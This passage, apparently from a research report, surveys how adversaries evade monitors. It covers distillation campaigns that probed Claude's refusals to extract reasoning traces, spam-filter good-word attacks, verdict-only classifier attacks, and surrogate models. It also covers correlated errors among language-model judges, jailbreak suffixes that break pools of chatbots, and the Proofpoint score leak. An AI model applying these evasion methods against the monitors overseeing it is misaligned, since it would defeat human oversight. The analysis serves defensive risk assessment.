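|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
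| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Moonshot and DeepSeek, for example, passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers, so not every exchange was a question designed to extract something.

Anthropic has a commercial interest, and outsiders can't check its logs, but US security agencies make similar accusations. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies and lists models from several American developers as targets. The agencies say the companies deliberately spread their requests across providers and switched automatically to another route when one blocked them.

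Much of the contest concerns reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Traces make especially good training material, so developers hide or summarise them. Anthropic says one company sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority, and the company then built a larger campaign on the few techniques that had worked. This was a boundary search in which the company sent harmful requests and used refusals as feedback. It shows that a low success rate in testing needn't deter an adversary who can reuse each success.

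Developers have since made extraction harder. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who had been getting its models to reveal hidden reasoning since early July 2026, without breaking any encryption. In November, its *Combatting adversarial distillation* described a defense that combines model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. For a campaign as large as Alibaba's, a 99% cut would still leave about 1.5 million exchanges.

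These campaigns are better evidence of how many probes a determined organisation can send than of how quickly it could copy a monitor. An answer to a coding task can run to thousands of words, all useful for training, while a monitor's verdict is a single yes or no. The goal also differs, because a student model can gain the original's abilities without sharing its mistakes. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, those abilities depend partly on how many outputs are collected and how much computing power is used for training. Anthropic adds that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to distilled models, so a student could be very good at programming and still be a poor guide to what Claude refuses.

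Part of DeepSeek's campaign came closer to copying a monitor. Anthropic found DeepSeek asking Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, with the grades used to help train another model. A monitor also grades what it reads, and someone who collects enough of its grades can train a model to reproduce them.

### Good words and spam filters

An adversary who only wants to get a message through can look for changes that make the filter accept it, without first copying the classifier. Lowd and Meek measured how well this works on real email in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. Spammers had noticed that filters treat some words as signs of legitimate mail and had begun adding those words to their advertisements.

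Lowd and Meek trained two spam filters on 500,000 messages from before May 2004 that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. They tested the filters on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of May. Both filters add up weights for about 290,000 words and other features and compare the total with a threshold. The naive Bayes filter sets each word's weight separately, by comparing how often the word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The maximum entropy filter, a logistic model, adjusts all the weights together to separate the two kinds of mail as well as possible.

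The researchers set both thresholds to give a false alarm rate of 10%. Some of those false alarms were users' labelling errors, but the rate is still far above what an email provider would accept. They briefly tried 5% and found the filters easier to evade. A spammer has to change a message less to get it past a more lenient filter, so one with SpamAssassin's false alarm rate of 0.06% might be even easier to evade.

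To compare the filters, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. On this scale, adding words whose weights total −1 gets half of the blocked spam through. The feature most helpful to a spammer had a weight of −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter. At the same false alarm rate, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less ordinary spam, but a spammer who found its most negative words could lower a message's score much more with each one.

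Without any feedback, the spammer has to guess the words. Random dictionary words backfired and made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them. Very common English words helped a little, but the spammer needed about 850 to 2,100 of them. The best guesses were words that appear in a public archive of spam but are far more frequent in ordinary English. The number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through then depended on where the English came from:

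| Source of ordinary English | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters news articles | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 159 | 256 |
| Usenet discussions | 257 | 149 |

Lowd and Meek summarize this result as fewer than 150 words for either filter. But the best word source for one filter was the worst for the other, and a spammer without feedback doesn't know which filter is in use. For that spammer, the safest source in the table is spoken English, which takes up to 256 words.

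With feedback, the spammer can test words one at a time. The search first finds two messages that differ by a single word, one just inside the flagged region and one just outside. The spammer then adds each candidate word to the barely flagged message. If the filter accepts the result, the word helps. A longer search also ranks the helpful words by comparing them with words that make a message look worse. The numbers of words and probes for half of the blocked spam were:

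| Method | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public text | 112 words, no probes | 149 words, no probes |
| Taking the first helpful words found | 59 words, 3,083 probes | 20 words, 4,262 probes |
| Looking for the most helpful words | 29 words, 61,982 probes | 9 words, 68,987 probes |

The probe counts are averages, and a minority of difficult searches raises them. In more than 60% of trials, the simpler search found 100 helpful words in under 1,000 probes. The adversary also doesn't need a large vocabulary. In related work on finding the smallest change, Lowd and Meek found that searching 1,000 words worked almost as well as searching 23,000.

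Lowd and Meek also let the spammer add up to 100 words per message, drawn from lists of 1,000. The naive Bayes filter then blocked 62.5% less spam than before with the simpler list and 87.2% less with the better one. The maximum entropy filter blocked 99.8% and 99.9% less. Training the maximum entropy filter to avoid large weights forced the spammer to use 60 to 100% more words, but it remained easier to evade than naive Bayes.

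Retraining both filters on altered messages restored their performance almost completely. In the worst case, the retrained filter blocked 0.15% less spam than the original had before the attack. However, the test messages contained words from the same lists as the messages used for retraining, so the experiment shows that retraining can work against a known list, but not how long a spammer would need to find a new one.

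The value of the longer search depends on how many mailboxes the filter protects. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 probes reasonable for getting 10 million messages through, or one probe for every hundred messages. For a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts, they thought even 10,000 probes might be too many.

### Searching images and files with verdicts alone

Email filters that add up a weight for each word are easy to search because a word that helps one message get through usually helps others too. In a neural-network image classifier, the effect of changing one pixel depends on the other pixels. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how many probes it took to make a classifier give an image a chosen wrong label without changing any pixel by more than a small amount. The median successful attack took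 11,550 probes when the classifier returned all its scores. When it returned only a label, the median was about 2.7 million, more than 200 times as many.

Someone evading a monitor has an easier task, since any change that gets the input accepted will do. The methods have also improved. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2020) start from an accepted image on the boundary and send slightly altered versions of it. The verdicts show roughly which way the boundary faces. The attack uses this to move closer to the image they want, returns to the boundary by binary search, and repeats. They reported useful results with 1,000 to 20,000 probes. More probes mostly make the change to the image smaller, so an adversary who doesn't mind a visible change can stop early.

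With malware, the altered file must also still run and do its damage. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) opened every altered PDF file on an isolated test machine to check that it still behaved maliciously. They used the classifiers' scores to guide their search, and evaded two PDF malware classifiers with all 500 malicious files they started from. In *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, Dang, Huang and Chang (2017) evaded the same two classifiers every time using only their verdicts. In place of the classifiers' scores, they scored each file by how many further changes it needed before it was accepted or stopped working.

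In *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2021), Demetrio and colleagues avoided the repeated testing by adding only harmless content that never runs. A few hundred probes per file were enough to evade two published classifiers, again even when the classifiers returned only verdicts. Both classifiers inspect files without running them. Content that never runs would not fool a monitor that watches what a program does.

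### When a rough surrogate is enough

An adversary often doesn't need an exact copy of a monitor, only one that shows which feature to change and roughly how far. Suppose the linear monitor computes 3*a* + 2*b* + *c* and flags anything above 5, while the adversary's surrogate uses 2.5*a* + 2.2*b* + 0.8*c* with the same threshold. Starting from (2, 1, 1), lowering *a* to 0.8 brings the surrogate's score down to the threshold, but the real monitor scores that input at 5.4 and flags it. If the adversary allows a margin for error and lowers *a* to 0.5, the real score is 4.5 and the input passes. This lowers *a* by 1.5, compared with the minimum of about 1.33.

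Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018), in *'Security Theater'*, make the same argument for curved boundaries. A straight-line approximation lowers the adversary's success rate, but the adversary can compensate by sending more attacks. They tested two methods on ten datasets, three of them from security, using only accept-or-reject feedback. One method built a surrogate of the classifier, and the other collected accepted inputs and generated variations on them. On average, over 95% of the attacks got past classifiers that looked more than 90% accurate to their owners.

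That result needs careful interpretation because the adversary could send any input. Sethi and colleagues generated lists of feature values and counted each one the classifier accepted as a success. But a variation on a legitimate email will often be accepted because it is still a legitimate email. The experiment shows how easily an adversary can map what a classifier accepts, but not how many of the accepted inputs would work as attacks.

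A rough surrogate is much less useful to an adversary who gets only one attempt. Suppose the monitor would accept 20 of 10,000 harmful inputs, and the surrogate agrees with it on 99% of the accepted inputs and 99% of the flagged ones. The surrogate then accepts nearly all of those 20, but also about 100 that the monitor flags. An adversary who picks at random from the inputs the surrogate accepts has only about a one in six chance of getting past the monitor, even though the surrogate is wrong on just 1% of all inputs.

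If the adversary can test candidates on the real monitor, though, a success rate of one in six means finding an evasion would take about 6attempts. Without the surrogate, only one in 500 candidates would pass, so it would take about 500. Researchers who copied a filter made by the email security company Proofpoint likewise used their copy to find promising messages for the real one.

Surrogates also fail when they are wrong about the features that matter most. One example is the word lists made by comparing word frequencies in Reuters articles and spam. A naive Bayes filter sets its weights in nearly the same way, so the lists amount to a surrogate built without any probes. They worked well against naive Bayes, but the maximum entropy filter had learned different weights from the same messages, and the spammer needed more than six times as many words against it.

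### Costs outside the laboratory

Most of these experiments, like the theorems, assume that an attacker can probe without consequences. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that researchers should count flagged probes separately from accepted ones, because real institutions react mainly to suspicious inputs. They found that existing verdict-only attacks sent many flagged probes. Their own versions cut this number by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but often needed many more probes in total.

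In the spam experiment, most candidate words didn't help, so most test messages stayed flagged. If an email provider closed each account after 50 flagged messages and nearly all the probes were flagged, the simpler search against the maximum entropy filter would use up about 85 accounts and the longer one nearly 1,400. That could easily make the attack impractical for a spammer who has to set up each account by hand.

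An adversary who buys accounts in bulk could keep searching despite bans. Even the longer search would take fewer than three probes per account if spread over the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's first report. Anthropic also says that Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts after losing a pool of nearly 5,000. Bans make the search more expensive, but the expense may still be low for a large organisation compared with what it gains.

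Experiments also usually keep the classifier fixed, as the theorems do. Outside the laboratory, a change of model can spoil an adversary's search, but the adversary can adapt, as MiniMax did within a day, or choose another target. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to extract cybersecurity abilities from Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Zhipu reportedly turned to an older Claude model and another company's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

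In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris conclude that most companies needn't build models hardened against such attacks. Hardened models cost far more to train and make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. If a normal model is 95% accurate, 1% of its inputs are attacks and all errors cost the same, then by their formula a hardened model is worthwhile only if it is at least 94.05% accurate, even before counting training costs.

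The conclusion depends heavily on those assumptions, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If a missed attack is weighted ten times as heavily as an ordinary error, a hardened model is the better choice under the same formula even when its accuracy is as low as about 86%. The share of inputs that are attacks can also change. It may be close to zero for a company with an unusual model that nobody has studied, and much higher once that company switches to a monitor that adversaries have already learned to evade elsewhere.

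Laboratory experiments can also make attacks look harder than they are. A researcher normally starts from nothing and sends every probe, whereas adversaries can trade what they learn. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company SenseTime trained on Claude conversations it bought from resellers, who had recorded their own users' chats. SenseTime needed no accounts to get those answers, so limits on its own probing could not have stopped it.

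## Measurements of how alike separately run models are

An adversary can reuse an evasion from one institution at another only if the second monitor makes the same mistake. That is almost certain when both institutions run the same model with similar settings. When they buy from different vendors or train their own models, the overlap in mistakes is unclear until someone measures it. Market surveys show roughly which institutions share a supplier. Researchers have also compared the errors of hundreds of models directly, though mostly on exam questions and other tasks where nobody was trying to deceive the models.

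### How concentrated the supply is

British regulators regularly ask financial firms where their AI comes from. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that a third of all AI uses came from outside suppliers, up from 17% two years earlier. The three largest suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers.

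The regulators repeated the survey for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports the new figure, which covers only the systems that matter most to firms. It isn't comparable with the earlier figure of one third, which covered every use of AI. A Chinese news report on the survey, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), adds that three suppliers held 79% of the cloud and computing relationships. Only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and their answers were self-reported.

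These shares imply less overlap than they seem to. If the top three suppliers split their 44% evenly, the chance that two randomly chosen model relationships from 2024 are both with the same one of the three is 3 × 0.147², or about 6%. If one supplier had 30% and the other two 7% each, it would be 10%. For cloud and computing in 2026, the same calculation gives at least 21%. But two banks can rent computers from the same company and run unrelated models on them. Sharing a cloud supplier would then expose both banks to the same outage, but it would not make an evasion that works at one more likely to work at the other.

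Market share can also understate or overstate how alike monitors are. Two vendors may have built their monitors on the same pretrained model, which would not be visible in a list of suppliers. A bank that relies on its supplier's assurances may not know which model is underneath. A vendor may also train a separate model for each customer, so that its customers' monitors have different boundaries.

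Regulators know they lack the data. The Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, included a case study on dependence on a few providers in its *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (2025). According to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the board lists third-party dependencies and market correlations among the risks that are particularly hard to monitor. The Bank of England reports in its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that a group of public and private bodies in Britain is now studying the concentration of model providers.

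### Shared components and shared failures

Bommasani and colleagues tested directly whether models built from the same components fail on the same cases. Their measure compares how often all the models fail together with how often they would do so by chance:

*H* = (share of cases on which every model fails) / (product of the models' individual failure rates)

Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of frauds. If their misses are unrelated, all three miss the same fraud 0.1% of the time. If all three instead miss the same fraud 2% of the time, *H* is 20. A fraudster picking frauds at random would then need about 50 attempts to find one that gets past all three, instead of about 1,000.

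The first experiments used German loan records and US census answers. The researchers compared models trained on the same records with models that each got their own records from the same source. Models trained on shared records generally failed together more often, across three datasets and four types of model, though in some runs the difference disappeared or reversed. The models' individual error rates were nearly identical in both conditions, so an institution that checks only its own monitor's accuracy would not find out whether its mistakes coincide with those of other institutions' monitors.

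The gap between the two arms narrowed as the training sets grew. Models trained on large samples from the same population are very similar, so keeping the records separate makes little difference. Two banks that each train on millions of ordinary card payments could end up with similar boundaries without exchanging any data.

Shared pretrained models gave mixed results. For images, Bommasani and colleagues trained models to recognise earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some models were trained from scratch, and others were built on CLIP, a model pretrained on a huge collection of images and captions. The researchers expected the models built on CLIP to fail together more often, but the models trained from scratch had the most joint failures. The researchers suggest that these models had learned the quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training kept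 the others from doing so.

Models built on the same pretrained model failed together more often when the researchers left it unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top than when they retrained all of it. This held for both images and text. With text, retraining just 0.08% of the pretrained model's parameters produced about as many joint failures as retraining everything, so the share of parameters two models have in common is a poor guide to how alike their mistakes are. For monitors, the results suggest that a vendor who only adds a small classifier to a popular base model is more exposed to shared failures than one who retrains the model thoroughly.

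These experiments probably understate the overlap between monitors in one respect, because the models compared performed different tasks. There is little reason to expect a model that detects earrings to fail on the same photograph as one that detects necklaces, but two monitors that detect the same kind of fraud have much more in common.

### Mistakes that language models have in common

Some monitors are language models that read a message or a proposed action and judge it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared several hundred language models on multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

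| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Looking only at questions both models get wrong matters because two good models agree on most questions by being right. The chance figures assume that models pick among the wrong answers at random. But some wrong answers are more tempting than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so part of the agreement above chance comes from the questions.

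Models agreed more often when they shared a developer or an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they were unrelated. On HELM, the researchers' regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy and about 74% for two that are one standard deviation more accurate. Sharing a developer adds only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same gain in accuracy adds about 5 points, a shared developer 7 and a shared architecture 8. Institutions that each choose the best model available may therefore get similar mistakes even if the models come from different companies.

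A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models, so anyone surveying suppliers would have counted them as independent.

The researchers also simulated employers who use language models to rank applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 employers use the same model for the same job, 75% of applicants get no interviews. If the employers rank applicants independently at random, about 0.3% get none. When each employer used a different language model, about 20% got none, so the models still agreed far more than independent rankings would. Some of this agreement is legitimate, since some applicants don't suit the job.

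Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure they call CAPA, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two monitors are each right on 90% of inputs and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 82% of inputs, 81% because both are right and 1% because both are wrong. If they instead agree on 95%, CAPA is (0.95 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.72. Both are then wrong on 7.5% of inputs, so three-quarters of each monitor's mistakes are shared with the other. The full measure uses the probabilities models assign to each answer, so two models that give similar probabilities to the same options count as similar even if their final answers differ.

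Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, and the few models with a different architecture were not clearly an exception to it. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The pattern is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that making a model more capable makes its mistakes more like those of other models.

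The same researchers had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to its own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a more accurate Llama model only 67% of the time. A monitor that resembles the AI agent it watches could have the same weakness, because it would tend to accept errors it would have made itself.

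### From wrong answers to wrong verdicts

A monitor can be wrong about a given input in only one way, so two monitors that both misjudge it must give the same verdict. Kim and colleagues' measure would therefore always be 100% for monitors. The useful measure is how often both are wrong about the same input.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine language models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. For each pair of models, Kohli calculated the correlation between their records of right and wrong answers. The average correlation, *φ*, converts into a number of independent votes:

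*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

With *k* = 9 models and *φ* = 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise it above 1/*φ*, about 2.6. The majority vote of all nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their mistakes were unrelated, this would happen on about one item in 25,000, given their individual error rates of 28% to 36%. Dividing the observed rate by the expected rate gives an *H*, Bommasani and colleagues' measure, of about 1,300. *H* rises quickly with the number of models, so it is only comparable between groups of the same size. The items were deliberately difficult, and a third came from those on which people disagreed most, but differences in difficulty explained only 7 to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of nine independent voters.

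For an adversary, the 51 items matter more than the 2.18 votes, because every model in a varied group fails on them and they turned up without anyone searching for them. But an adversary can only use misses, and in just over half of the mistaken answers on those items, the models saw a contradiction that most people did not, which is closer to a false alarm. If monitors' joint mistakes were mostly false alarms, they would annoy customers everywhere without helping anyone evade the monitors. Institutions that want to know how exposed they are should count joint misses separately from joint false alarms.

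### Why an evasion carries over

Joint mistakes on ordinary inputs make transfer more likely, but they don't measure it. The usual explanation for transfer is that models trained on similar data rely on similar features, so a change that weakens one of those features moves the input towards the accepted side of several models' boundaries at once.

In a linear monitor, changing an input by *δ* changes the score by *w* · *δ*, the sum of each feature's change multiplied by its weight. In the earlier example, lowering *a* from 2 to 0.5 got the input (2, 1, 1) past both the monitor that computes 3*a* + 2*b* + *c* and its rough surrogate. Another monitor with the same threshold of 5 computes *a* + 2*b* + 3*c*. It scores the original input 7 and the changed input 5.5, so it flags both. All three models flag the original input, but the change evades only the two whose largest weight is on *a*.

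In a neural network, the weights effectively differ from one input to another, but the same principle applies. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which researchers translated one language model's internal representation of a text into another's, which is evidence that large models learn similar features. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues list a decade of work in which evasions transferred between image classifiers, and more recently between chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests.

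Training monitors on similar data does not always make them alike. Lowd and Meek's two spam filters showed that the training method can matter as much as the data.

### Counting attacks on a whole pool

A transfer rate describes how far a single evasion spreads. An adversary may be willing to find two or three, and would then want to know how many institutions they open up between them. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' measure, systemic adversarial robustness (SAR), is built around this. For a pool of *M* models:

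SAR = (1/*M*) × (the fewest inputs that together fool at least (1 − *δ*)*M* models)

Here *δ* is the share of models that the adversary is allowed to miss. The inputs must all be variations on the same original that change it by no more than a set limit. A low SAR means that a few of these inputs are enough to evade most of the models in the pool.

Suppose there are five monitors. Input *a* fools monitors 1, 2 and 3, input *b* fools monitors 3 and 4, and input *c* fools only monitor 5.

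| Monitors to fool | Smallest set of inputs | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | *a* | 0.2 |
| 4 of 5 | *a* and *b*, or *a* and *c* | 0.4 |
| 5 of 5 | *a*, *b* and *c* | 0.6 |

If *b* fools monitors 4 and 5 instead, each input still fools as many monitors as before, so the transfer rates stay the same. But *a* and *b* now fool all five monitors between them, so SAR at full coverage falls from 0.6 to 0.4. SAR depends on which monitors the same input fools, which an average transfer rate leaves out.

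Finding the fewest inputs is a version of the set-cover problem. Each input corresponds to the set of monitors it fools, and the task is to choose as few sets as possible that together contain the required number of monitors. No known efficient method always finds the exact answer. Nobody has a list of the sets either, because the only way to learn which monitors an input fools is to build the input and try it.

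The researchers therefore use a greedy estimate. They search for an input that fools as many models as possible, remove those models from the pool, and repeat the search on the rest. If an input aimed at all the remaining models fools none of them, they attack one model at a time. In the example above, this picks *a* first and then *b* and *c* in either order, which is the best possible answer. The greedy method does not always find the best answer. With six monitors and inputs that fool {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5} and {3, 4, 6}, it starts with the first input and ends up using all three, although the second and third would have been enough.

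Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues proved a limit on how far off the greedy method can be. Let *k*\* be the true minimum, *k̂* the greedy estimate and *τ* the number of models to fool. Let *α* be the quality of the search, so that *α* = 0.5 means each search finds an input that fools at least half as many remaining models as the best input would. Then:

*k*\* ≤ *k̂* ≤ (1 + ln *τ* / *α*) *k*\*

If *k*\* inputs are enough, at least one of them must fool 1/*k*\* or more of the models that still need to be fooled. The search therefore finds an input that fools at least *α*/*k*\* of those models, and the number remaining shrinks by at least that fraction each time. With eight models, a true minimum of two inputs and a perfect search, the first input fools at least four models and the second fools at least two of the other four. Continuing this way, the method finishes after at most four inputs.

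The guarantee is loose for pools of this size. With eight models, the estimate can be up to 3.1 times the true minimum if the search is perfect, and up to 5.2 times if *α* = 0.5. The researchers can't observe *α*, and no efficient attack can guarantee any particular value of it. Searches err only by missing inputs that exist, so the estimates tend to make a pool look more varied than it is.

SAR also behaves oddly when one model can't be broken. If no set of inputs reaches the required coverage, the researchers set SAR to 1, the same value as for a pool in which every model needs its own attack. If one input fooled seven of eight models and no input fooled the eighth, SAR at full coverage would be 1, even though an adversary content with seven would need only that one input. SAR at partial coverage is more informative for an adversary who wants as many victims as possible but doesn't need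 all of them.

### Learning from the same teacher

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on small classifiers of handwritten digits. They built three pools of 20 classifiers. Those in the least varied pool differed only in their random starting weights, while those in the most varied also differed in architecture and training data. The most varied pool took noticeably more attacks to break. They then had a single teacher model label 240,000 images and trained all 20 classifiers in that pool further on those labels. Breaking 85% of the pool now took fewer attacks, although the classifiers were about as hard to fool individually as before.

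This may be their most relevant experiment for monitors, even though the task is simple. A vendor who needs millions of labelled examples can have a large language model label them and then train a small, cheap monitor on the result. If several vendors used the same large model for this, they would be doing roughly what the researchers did to the 20 classifiers.

The larger experiments used language models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and then also on that of Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers took 100 harmful requests and counted how many different additions to a request it took to make the models comply. The averages were:

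| Pool | Models to break | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models | all 8 | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Eight models | 4 | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| Six models | all 6 | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Six models | 3 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

The common teachers had their largest effect on the number of attacks needed to break every model. Before any further training, it took little more than one attack to break half of the six-model pool, which included five models from the Qwen family, and about two to break half of the eight-model pool, which came from five developers. DeepSeek-R1 accounted for most of the decline in the larger pool and Claude for most of it in the smaller one, so there is no sign that one teacher is generally worse than the other.

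These numbers can fall because the models have become more alike, or because further training has weakened each model's refusals. The researchers counted a model as broken without any attack if it complied with the unaltered request. In a separate pool of ten small models, individual resistance fell by 5.3% while SAR at 85% coverage fell by 15.0%, so some of the decline probably came from weaker individual models and the rest from shared weaknesses. The pool of six is harder to interpret because its models had no safety training to begin with.

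The counts also depend on how good the attack is. By the bound above, the true average could be as low as 1.8 even if a perfect greedy search averages 5.408 attacks. If the attack happened to suit the retrained models better, the counts would fall even if the true minimum stayed the same. The researchers found the same trend with several other attacks, which makes this explanation less likely. But one of those comparisons is weak because they chose the most vulnerable requests separately for the original and retrained models.

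An outside adversary would find all this harder. The main attack used the probabilities that every model in the pool assigned to each possible next word, and could try up to 60,000 candidates per request. Few institutions would reveal as much about their monitors or allow as many probes. But an adversary with a good surrogate for each monitor could run the search privately and send the real monitors only the results.

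Finally, the additions that broke these chatbots were strings of text chosen to make them begin their answers helpfully. A monitor doesn't have to answer the request, and it might flag such a string because it looks strange. The results show that training on a common teacher can concentrate weaknesses in a pool of models from different developers. Measuring how strongly it does so for fraud monitors or spam filters would require repeating the experiment on those systems, with evasions that still cause the intended harm.

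## Case reports from email filtering and antivirus software

Companies seldom publish how their monitors fail, and criminals have no reason to reveal their methods. Most public evidence about commercial monitors therefore comes from security researchers who announced a weakness, the vendors' replies, and criminal trials. These sources confirm that people probe real products and that some pay for the means to do it.

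### Scores in returned mail

Proofpoint filters email for other organisations. One of its engines, MLX, uses machine learning to score messages for spam. The filter wrote scoring details into each message's header, the technical information that mail programs normally hide, so that customers could see the results in their other systems.

The header could also reach outsiders. If someone wrote to an address that didn't exist, the filter scored the message and passed it to the organisation's own mail server. That server found no such mailbox and returned the message to the sender, with the scores still in the header. A spammer could therefore collect scores without having a mailbox behind the filter.

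Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, released scored messages and code for training a copy of Proofpoint's scoring model on them. They had presented the work at DerbyCon, a security conference. *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, states that an attacker could use the copy to write emails that receive better scores. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, reports that the researchers did use what they learned to get messages past the live system. Neither entry gives a success rate.

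Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) confirms the leak but disputes its importance. The company updated its spam rules every five minutes, so a copy of the filter would start going out of date almost at once. But if most updates add rules against new spam campaigns and don't change the weights of ordinary words, a copy could stay fairly accurate for those words much longer. Proofpoint didn't publish a measurement of how quickly a copy would become useless.

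The company also pointed out that the copied score was an interim score that the product did not use directly to block spam. The copy is therefore a rougher surrogate, but it is still useful if changes that improve the interim score usually improve the final one too.

The strongest part of Proofpoint's reply is its statement that the vast majority of its customers also used a newer engine, which updates in real time and separately for each recipient. To reach those customers, a spammer would have to get past this engine too. A spammer who works out what it accepts for one recipient learns much less about what it accepts for the next than they would with a shared filter.

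Customers who relied on MLX alone lacked that protection, and the company did not say how many there were. An attacker might find even a small share of customers worth targeting, because collecting scores from returned mail probably takes little effort.

Proofpoint rated the problem 3.7 out of 10 for severity, describing it as a minor information leak that is hard to exploit, though it also noted in the rating that working attack code existed. The scale measures harm to a single affected system, so the rating doesn't depend on how many organisations used the filter.

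Proofpoint recommended that customers reject mail to unknown recipients before it reaches their own servers, which stops the scores from being returned. Customers could also remove the header containing the scores, which had been included for their convenience. Proofpoint said that removing it would not make the filter less effective.

### Random words and tested words

Proofpoint's case involved researchers, but spammers had been trying since at least the early 2000s to find words that make filters more likely to let a message through. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reviewed the evidence on whether this worked against Bayesian filters, like the naive Bayes filter that Lowd and Meek tested.

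Vendors disagreed about whether spammers could defeat Bayesian filters by adding innocent words, and their opinions tended to follow their commercial interests. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, claimed that spammers could. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, reported that such tricks had little if any success, although they appeared very frequently in spam.

Experiments with random words mostly supported Process Software. When Graham-Cumming added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. Lowd and Meek also found that random dictionary words made messages look more like spam. Results for other filters were less clear. Wittel and Wu got spam past SpamBayes by adding 100 random words or 50 common English ones, but neither addition worked against another filter, CRM-114. Critics objected that their test messages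 lacked most of the header information that such filters normally use.

Spammers may have kept adding random words because they didn't know the words were useless. Or they may have known and carried on because adding them took no effort and helped against a few filters. Frequent use of a trick is therefore weak evidence that it works, or that the people using it have tested it.

Testing which messages got through made a large difference. In a second attack, Graham-Cumming put a remote image in each message to show whether it had been delivered. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had identified a small set of words that could get spam through. This was a researcher's demonstration, so it shows that testing on a real mail system can work, but not how many spammers did it.

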